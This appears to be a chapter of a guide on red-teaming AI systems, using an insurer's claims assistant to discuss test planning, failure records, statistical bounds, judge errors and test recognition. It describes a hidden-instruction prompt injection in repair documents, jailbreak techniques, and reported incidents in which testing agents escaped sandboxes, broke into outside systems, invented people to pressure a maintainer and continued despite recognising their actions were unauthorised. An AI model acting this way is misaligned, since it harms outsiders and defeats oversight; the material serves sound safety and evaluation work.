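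The insurer should first decide which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early model without safeguards can show what it is capable of, but a later version may make the results obsolete. If testers wait for the finished product, they see all of its defences, but customers are already using it. The insurer is close to release, so it tests the version it intends to release before customers get it. It freezes everything that could affect the result, from the model's settings to the clerk's approval step. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, neither version will have been fully tested.

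Next, the team sets out the threat models and hazards. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, for each area, what the risk is, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. For S1, a customer with chest pain might delay calling an ambulance because of a bad answer to an honest question. For C1, a repair firm might submit a document that gets it money from the insurer or lets it read another customer's file. For R1, the cause could be a mistake by a customer or clerk, ordinary fraud or an attack. The team also records the false advice about the boiler, although none of the three requirements covers it yet.

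The hazards determine who should do the testing. OpenAI gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-4, but it was more concerned with misleading images and bias when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3. The insurer needs people who can attack software through documents, people who write like its customers, and a fraud investigator who knows what thieves already try. Its own staff can first suggest where to look, and outsiders can then add independence and skills the insurer lacks. The doctors who judge the answers for S1 should not also write the questions, because they might judge answers to their own trick questions too harshly.

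Testers also need the right access. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish an API, which lets testers send thousands of inputs automatically, from the ordinary product, which shows what customers would see. The S1 testers should use the ordinary product, while the C1 testers get only the access the requirement allows. The C1 testers can be told to explore freely, but the S1 testers need a fixed plan so that the insurer can calculate a rate.

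The insurer then divides the work between people, who are better at inventing attacks and noticing unexpected kinds of harm, and programs, which are better at trying a thousand variations of an attack. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed method in which testers write the first examples by hand and a program generates more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the best current practice as a mixture of automated and manual attacks.

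For C1, the requirement allows 40 hours of testers' time but sets no limit on computer time, and a program could submit more documents overnight than the team could write in a year. The insurer should fix the number of automated submissions before the campaign starts. Otherwise the result will depend partly on how much computing the testers could afford.

### Which test answers which requirement

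S1 needs a sample of ordinary use, because it limits a rate among ordinary customers. C1 needs adaptive attack, in which testers adjust each attempt based on the last one's result. R1 needs both, plus business data that no red team can produce.

| Evidence | For S1 | For C1 | For R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of ordinary conversations about symptoms | Rate of dangerous advice | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
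| Random sample of ordinary refund requests | Almost nothing | Occasional clues | Losses from honest errors and common fraud |
| 40 hours of adaptive attack through documents | New hazards, but no rate | Number of forbidden payments and disclosures | Loss per successful attack, but not the number of attacks |
| The insurer's claims and fraud records | Symptoms that customers mention | Likely attackers and motives | Number and size of refunds, and past fraud |

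The insurer must not add the attack results to the S1 sample, because the testers chose those conversations expecting them to go wrong. If testers provoke dangerous advice in 30 of 100 conversations, this does not mean that 30 per cent of ordinary customers would get such advice.

Even the ordinary sample is partly a guess before release. The insurer can draw it from old letters or conversations with volunteers, but people may write differently to a machine than to a clerk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that real users often behave differently from what developers assumed. The insurer should therefore repeat the S1 sample with real conversations in the first weeks after release.

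For R1, the insurer has to know its exposure, meaning how many refunds the assistant pays and how large they can be. Suppose it expects 8,000 refunds a month. It runs the assistant on a random sample of last year's requests, and auditors find that 1 per cent of the refunds would have been wrongful, by 120 euros on average. The expected monthly loss from honest errors and common fraud is then:

8,000 × 0.01 × 120 euros = 9,600 euros

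This leaves 10,400 euros for new kinds of attack before the total passes the limit of 20,000. If the red team finds an attack that extracts 300 euros each time, 35 successes a month would pass the limit. The finance director has to judge whether that many are likely, using the fraud records and the testers' knowledge of how much skill the attack took.

Some evidence can serve several purposes. The auditors who check the sample for wrongful refunds can also check it for wrongful refusals, which tests the requirement that people who are owed money get it. If a C1 tester's conversation contains bad medical advice, the doctors should see it. They add it to the list of hazards and perhaps write new questions about it, but do not change the S1 rate.

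### Running the tests and recording what fails

The insurer runs the ordinary sample and the attacks on separate copies of the frozen system, so that an attack that corrupts its copy cannot spoil the sample. The attacked copy contains only invented customers, because a tester who extracted a real customer's file would cause the disclosure that C1 forbids.

When something fails, the tester writes down what happened and runs the same input again. For a suspected hidden instruction, the comparison that C1 requires might take twenty runs with the instruction and twenty without it. A colleague then tries to reproduce the failure from the written record alone. A good record of the Therac-25 fault would have included the operator's typing speed.

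At OpenAI, Ahmad and colleagues asked testers to record the prompt and reply, the type of problem, a risk level, and notes on how they chose it. This suits a chatbot better than a system that takes actions, because the reply "your refund is on its way" does not show whether the assistant issued the refund. The record must therefore include the assistant's actions too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists logs of an agent's steps, tied to a particular version of the system, among the basic components of an agent, so that others can reproduce and audit its behaviour.

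The safety, security and risk reviewers need different facts about the same failure. One record can serve all of them if it keeps what the tester observed apart from what somebody later concludes. The record for the boiler attack might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| System | Frozen release version, with all settings | Everyone |
| Role and access | Dishonest repair firm that can submit documents and knows the safeguards | Security |
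| Effort | Six hours, eleventh document | Security, risk |
| Input | Original repair report and full conversation | Everyone |
| Expected behaviour | Tell the customer to leave the boiler off until an engineer has checked it | Safety |
| Actual behaviour | Told the customer that the boiler was safe to relight, took no other action | Everyone |
| Reproduction | 14 of 20 attempts with the hidden text, 0 of 20 without | Everyone |
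| Safeguards | Document reader passed on the hidden text, and no clerk reviews advice | Security |
| People at risk | Everyone in the home | Safety |
| Exposure | About 600 repair reports a month | Risk |
| Possible loss | Compensation and legal costs, amount unknown | Risk |
| Requirement | None yet, new one needed for advice about the home | Everyone |

The table has no overall score because the tester should not have to decide alone how a possible death compares with a possible lawsuit. "Unknown" is also a useful entry, because the finance director might read a blank as zero and not realize that someone still has to estimate the cost.

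The record may also matter to other companies, since another product that uses the same model could have the same weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends standard templates for reporting flaws and coordination centres that pass reports to everyone affected, such as subscribers to news about a particular model. The insurer could send its supplier the system version, the input and the reproduction results, but keep its loss estimates private. It should also restrict access to the full record because it contains a working attack.

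### When a test harms outsiders

When Ahmad and colleagues wrote in November 2024, outside testing largely meant experts examining what a model would say or draw. Their table of access types lists several drawbacks of testing a model without safeguards: it is harder to use, does not represent the final product and needs extra engineering. The table omits the risk that the test itself might hurt somebody. By the summer of 2026, models could work through long tasks on their own computers, and three organisations reported tests that had reached outside systems or people.

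All three switched off safeguards to measure whether models could carry out cyberattacks. This makes sense because if a filter is on and the model fails, the testers cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filter stopped it. But with the filter off, the only remaining protection may be the barrier around the test.

That barrier failed when OpenAI tested an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had run the test without the filters that its products use. It had relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in which the models could install software packages but not browse the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models were looking for solutions to the test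 when they exploited flaws in the sandbox's package service, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

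Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the warnings missed in May and June.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the connection was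 open, so the models did not have to break out. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real website.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

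The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left the internet connection open because the models needed to download tools and it wanted them to have the same resources as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

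It is still unclear how much the models were to blame and how much the tests were. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives more weight to the behaviour of the models, which had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

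Evidence supports both explanations. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Yet AISI saw agents misbehave even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Test planners should assume that both the setup and the agent can go wrong.

### Scope, network access, monitoring and stopping

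Testers should tell an agent exactly which systems it may attack and what it may do to them. Anthropic now asks its partners to write these limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, such as "you have no internet access". If such a statement is false, the agent may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the simulation. Testers should also check that each task can be solved within these limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

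Clear instructions alone are not enough. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits.

The network should therefore be closed by default, and testers should check that it is closed before every test. Anthropic's rules for partners allow no outside connection except to the model. Before a campaign, the partners should also have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the package service contained flaws that nobody knew about. Testers therefore need a second barrier that holds if the first fails, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one barrier.

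Closing the network may make a test underestimate the danger, because a model without internet access may perform worse than a real attacker would. AISI wants to keep some realism by controlling connections individually, and it will now require a reason for each decision to grant internet access. This is a reasonable compromise if testers report which connections they blocked, so that nobody mistakes a restricted result for the model's full ability.

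Someone also has to watch the test while it is running. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because its investigators had improved the monitor using what they knew about the incident. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its tests. It now uses a program that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

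On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue despite an alert. The company now wants clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Requiring staff to justify continuing is right because a missed attack may harm strangers, which is worse than losing some time to an unnecessary pause. The events of early July suggest that staff should also be able to explain what happened before they restart a run. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the people in charge of the response did not yet understand how the agents were communicating.

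The claims assistant is much less dangerous, because it can only read documents, answer customers and pay refunds. Its testers still need to know which documents and accounts they may use. The insurer disconnects the attacked copy from its bank and outgoing email, and checks the disconnection by trying to pay one cent to its own account. A member of the security team watches for attempted payments and disclosures during the attacks, and may stop the campaign without asking anyone. Before the first real attack, the insurer can set off a false alarm and time how long the team takes to shut the test down.

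## What red team results can and cannot prove

The insurer has finished the sample for S1, which allows dangerous medical advice in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations that mention symptoms. Its doctors read 3,000 such conversations and found no dangerous advice. The true rate could still be above zero, because an assistant that gives dangerous advice in 1 in 10,000 of these conversations would produce none in a sample of 3,000 about three times in four.

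### What 3,000 clean conversations show

Call the true rate *p*. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the true rate, the luckier the assistant must have been to produce a clean sample. Statisticians usually reject every rate at which such luck would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound:

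(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 conversations the bound is 0.000998, just under 1 in 1,000, so the assistant passes. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives almost the same answer. A sample of 1,000 conversations with no failures would have given a bound of about 1 in 330.

The 95 per cent means that if the insurer repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular assistant meets S1, which also depends on what the insurer had reason to believe before the test.

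Now suppose the doctors had found one dangerous answer. The observed rate would be 1 in 3,000, well within the limit, but the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 630. The insurer would have to solve a slightly longer equation, because it now rejects only rates at which *zero or one* failure would be unlikely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The assistant would then not have passed, but nobody would have shown that it breaks S1. An assistant that gives dangerous advice once in 5,000 conversations does so at a fifth of the rate S1 allows, yet it would fail at least once in a sample of 3,000 about 45 per cent of the time. The insurer can allow for one failure by planning a sample of about 4,750, but it must decide this in advance. If it stops at 3,000 after a clean result and continues to 4,750 only after a failure, an assistant exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass,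 which raises its probability of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

The bound also depends on conditions that cannot be checked with the formula. The conversations must be independent and must resemble those that customers will have. The doctors must catch every dangerous answer, and the assistant must behave in the test as it does with customers.

Test conversations can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the insurer's writers invented 300 medical situations and worded each in ten ways. If the assistant handles one wording of a situation well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so the 3,000 conversations contain less information than 3,000 independent ones would. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a correction from survey research, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations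 in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 3,000 conversations count as about 1,580. The bound becomes roughly 1 in 530, and the insurer can no longer claim to have met S1. Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups where the correlation is large.

Her example of a confusing published result comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Out of 328 prompts, four led to a response that was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, is missing.

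### Why a low average does not stop an attacker

Suppose the testers find a hidden instruction that obtains an improper refund in 2 per cent of attempts. A manager might conclude that the assistant is 98 per cent secure. An attacker can simply try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An average suits S1, because customers asking about a rash do not repeat the question until they get a dangerous answer. It does not suit C1, the ban on payments and disclosures caused by instructions in outsiders' documents, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. The number of attempts the insurer allows therefore matters as much as the rate. If it blocks a sender after ten attempts, his chance of succeeding falls from 87 per cent to 18 per cent, as long as he cannot return under another name.

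An average success rate also hides differences between documents. An average of 2 per cent could mean that every hidden instruction works 2 per cent of the time, or that 2 instructions in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. In the first case, an attacker who keeps sending the same document will eventually succeed. In the second, he has to try different documents until he finds one that works. The insurer should therefore record each document's success rate as well as the average.

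### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They use the analogy of a medical trial. If 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for three years and only 40 per cent on the old one do, doctors want to know what the survival rates would be for future patients. The trial estimates those unknown rates, and statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and it is useful only if somebody has specified what it estimates.

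To say this precisely, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- the success criteria, which state exactly what counts as undesirable behaviour
- the goal distribution, which states what attackers want and how often each goal occurs
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints

C1 already has success criteria, because a payment or disclosure counts as a successful attack only if the insurer's own rules would not allow it. It also has conditions, such as the 40 hours. It has no goal distribution, meaning the insurer has not said what share of attackers want a refund and what share want another customer's file. C1 doesn't need one because it allows no successes at all, but the insurer would need to state those shares before publishing an average such as "attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time".

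A comparison has to meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands answer the same question. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. Measurement validity means that the test measures the estimand, using suitable prompts and a reliable way of deciding which attacks succeeded.

Some published comparisons lack coherence. Huang and others reported success rates of 89 per cent for their jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival called GCG, both against a version of Meta's Llama 2. GCG adds a tuned string of characters to a harmful prompt. Huang's method leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. But for each prompt they drew 392 responses with their own method and counted only the most promising one, whereas they drew only one with GCG. A prompt that works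 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings or the repetition had made the difference. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, which make the choice of words more random. But the share of prompts that drew a harmful response at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature.

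A higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it also raised others from practically no chance of success to a small one. These effects roughly cancelled out in the average, so it did not show the changes in individual prompts' chances. For an attacker who can try 49 times, a small chance is far better than none, so more of the prompts became useful to him.

Repeating a plain prompt can rival an elaborate attack. Chu and others compared 17 jailbreaks and usually counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. They gave the plain prompts, with no jailbreak, one attempt each, and 31 per cent succeeded against Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same plain prompts 50 attempts at a high temperature, and 83 per cent succeeded. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88 per cent, and many of the others had stayed below 60. The two teams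 used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best jailbreak worked better than repetition. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these rates are also weak evidence of how well newer models resist attack. But more attempts still mean more chances to succeed against any model whose answers vary.

When the insurer compares the claims assistant before and after a repair, it should test both versions with the same goals, the same access and the same number of attempts. If the testers give the old version 100 attempts and the new one 20, they will probably achieve fewer of the goals on the new version even if the repair does nothing.

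### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The insurer can use an upper bound to rule out higher rates, but its directors may also want to know how much more confident they should be after a clean test. Kaur offers a way to calculate this in a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Other researchers have had little time to examine her work, so the algebra is worth checking.

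She compares two hypotheses, an unsafe system with failure rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptably safe one with a lower rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe:

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

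Her main example uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. She assumes that the safe system fails half as often as the unsafe one. The table also shows how a clean result would change the opinion of someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

| Failure rate of the unsafe system | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold change in the odds |
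|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

The same 520 prompts are therefore good evidence about a common failure and nearly worthless evidence about a rare one. The last column comes from solving the first equation for *n*. If *τ* is the ratio that the tester wants to reach and *r* is *p*ₛ divided by *p*ᵤ, the tester needs at least

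*n* = ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)]

Kaur derives *τ* from the harm each wrong decision would do. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, *τ* should be 0.01. The tester then needs 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100, or 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

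To apply the formula to S1, suppose the unsafe assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations and the safe one once in 2,000. The insurer's 3,000 clean conversations then have a likelihood ratio of 0.22, so a director who initially put the chance that the assistant is the unsafe one at 50 per cent should still put it at 18 per cent. The 95 per cent bound is correct, but it is based only on how surprising a clean sample would be at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and such a sample would be a little surprising at 1 in 2,000 too.

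### Failures too rare for any feasible benchmark

Every test has a budget. If *N* is the largest number of prompts that anyone could afford to run and score, the lowest failure rate about which a clean result is still informative is:

*p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

With 100,000 prompts, a safe rate that is half the unsafe rate, and an aim of only halving the odds, this comes to about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify safety against rarer failures, and that developers should rely on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. She does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

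The lowest failure rate that testing can detect depends on how many prompts testers can run and which systems they compare. If cheaper computing lets them run ten times as many prompts, this limit falls by a factor of ten. Distinguishing an unsafe system from one that never fails takes about half as many prompts as distinguishing it from one that fails half as often. Together, these two changes would lower the limit to about 1 in 1.4 million, so a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would still be about seven times too rare to detect.

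Kaur also compared the sizes of eight published test suites with these requirements. If a system fails 1 per cent of the time, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight have that many. If the system fails 1 time in 1,000, the suite needs 2,995 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. A system with that failure rate would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through AdvBench without a failure, and a 73 per cent chance of getting through the 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT.

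Detecting an improvement is even harder. If a new model halves a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15 per cent with the smallest suite to 59 per cent with the largest. Raising that chance to 80 per cent, enough for a reliable comparison, would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's calculations are better described as sample-size arithmetic than as an audit. They treat the suites as differing only in size, and they use assumed failure rates, not measured ones. The smallest suite, XSTest, actually measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges all of this, and the figures are still useful to anyone planning a test.

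Recalculating her main formulas and the figures above confirms them, but three of her statements need correction or care.

Kaur writes that, if an unsafe system fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. But both results are evidence for the safer system, because at that rate an unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 prompts and a safe one between two and three times. Kaur mentions later that a single failure can switch from being evidence of danger to being evidence of safety. For 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence of safety than one failure is of danger only if the unsafe system's failure rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

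The caption of another table describes two sets of results as differing by two orders of magnitude, but the values printed there, 3.17 and 2.92 bits, are nearly equal. The sets do differ in the number of attack campaigns behind them, with one for the first and five for the second.

She also gives the weight of a reproduced failure as 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the chance that the test reports a failure the system is not capable of. This is right only if the test always finds a failure the system is capable of. If the test finds such a failure with probability *q*, the weight is *q*/*ε*. For a test that finds the failure half the time and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, the weight is 50 instead of 100.

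### What a failed attack campaign is worth

A benchmark is a passive test because its prompts stay the same whatever the model replies. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to active attacks by replacing the failure rates with the probability that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

Suppose a red team would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the team would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Its attack success rate looks just as impressive, but its failure to break a system lowers the odds by only a third. If it would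 break both kinds equally often, its failure provides no evidence about whether the system is safe. A record of breaking every model tested therefore does not show that a red team can distinguish acceptable systems from unsafe ones.

Kaur made up these probabilities, and real ones are hard to obtain. The insurer could estimate the first by planting a weakness in a copy of the claims assistant, for instance by switching off a payment check, and giving the copy to several teams that do not know about it. If nine of ten teams find the weakness, a failed attack on the real assistant is good evidence that it has no weakness of that kind, though all ten might miss a subtler flaw. The second probability is easier to estimate for C1, because a team is very unlikely to reproduce a forbidden payment in an assistant that has no flaw that allows one.

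Independence matters even more here than in the S1 sample. Kaur's impossibility result requires attempts to be independent draws at a fixed rate, but an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose the next document. A skilled tester may take an afternoon to find a flaw that one ordinary letter in a million would trigger. Her result therefore limits benchmarks much more than it limits skilled attack. Kaur says the most important open question about her theorems is how adaptive testing performs on very rare failures.

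Adaptation also reduces what a clean campaign can prove. If the C1 team sends 60 documents in its 40 hours and all of them fail, Kaur insists that the insurer has one trial to report rather than 60 independent failures, because the same people pursued the same ideas. A new trial needs a new team, or at least a restart with nothing carried over.

For one clean trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent, so the result is compatible with a 95 per cent chance that the next team of the same standard breaks in. Five clean campaigns by separate teams would lower the bound to 45 per cent, and the insurer would need 59 to bring it below 5 per cent. The assistant still passes C1, which requires only that one informed team fail within 40 hours, but the insurer should not describe that pass as a low probability of attack.

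Red teams also vary in quality. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. They cite research that casts doubt on whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. They also warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources. This is a good reason to report who tested a system and under what conditions, since a success rate alone does not include that information.

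### Prompts that do not represent real use

A large test sample does not help if its conversations are unrepresentative of real use. In Kaur's extreme example, a system fails on a kind of request that makes up most of its real work but almost never appears in the test. It could pass a test of any size and still fail nearly every customer.

To see how far real benchmarks are from ordinary use, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real questions. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, as expected for sets of harmful requests. It doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks. Testing that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

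The prompts can also fail to represent the harm they are supposed to test. Chu and others wrote ten prompts for political activities that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and reported attack success rates above 80 per cent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the prompts with the policy and judged that complying with one would clearly break it, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Several asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, so a truthful "yes" might count as a successful attack.

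The assistant's claim that it can refund an invoice without approval is false, and the insurer would make the same mistake if it counted that claim as a breach of C1.

### Errors in deciding what failed

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge decides whether each response counts as a failure, and it can be wrong in both directions. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect the result. If *a* is the true success rate of an attack, the expected measured rate is:

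measured rate = (share of real successes that the judge catches) × *a* + (share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

In one example, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge correctly classifies about 80 per cent of the responses from each. Yet the measured success rates are 60 per cent for the first system and 46 per cent for the second, because the judge's error rates differ between them. For the first, it catches 90 per cent of the successful attacks but wrongly flags 30 per cent of the harmless responses. For the second, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent. A tester who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second system was much safer.

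Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one jailbreak study in which simple rules scored the attack as successful on 24 per cent of prompts for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Automatic judges make more mistakes on the strange responses that attacks produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. According to the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent, though its text gives 22 per cent as the share where they disagreed. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better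 than chance.

Repeated attempts make such false alarms more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 100 will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63 per cent of the time, so a persistent attack can appear to succeed against a system that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

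Comparing the judges to a coin flip is slightly unfair, because the labelled set contains unusually difficult cases. The researchers did not label responses that the first judge had rated safe, most of which were probably plain refusals that any judge could recognise. The set therefore also cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed, and a miss is a more serious error than a false alarm for anyone who wants to report zero failures.

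*Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns such misses in tests of agents that carry out transactions for customers over several messages. It proposes that testers measure how many failures their judge misses and use that figure to correct the reported quality, rather than just report it alongside. The correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which solves the equation above for *a*.

For S1 the insurer has to correct the upper bound, because correcting an estimate of zero for missed failures still gives zero. If the doctors catch 80 per cent of dangerous answers, their clean sample bounds only the rate of dangerous answers they would catch. Dividing that bound by 0.8 gives about 1 in 800, and the assistant no longer passes. To pass, it would need about 3,750 clean conversations instead of 3,000. If the judge catches only one dangerous answer in five, the bound is 1 in 200.

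The insurer can measure the doctors' miss rate by slipping in answers that specialists have already agreed are dangerous. It has less trouble with C1 because its own records show whether the assistant paid money or disclosed a file.

### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured whether models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

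The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so later models may do better.

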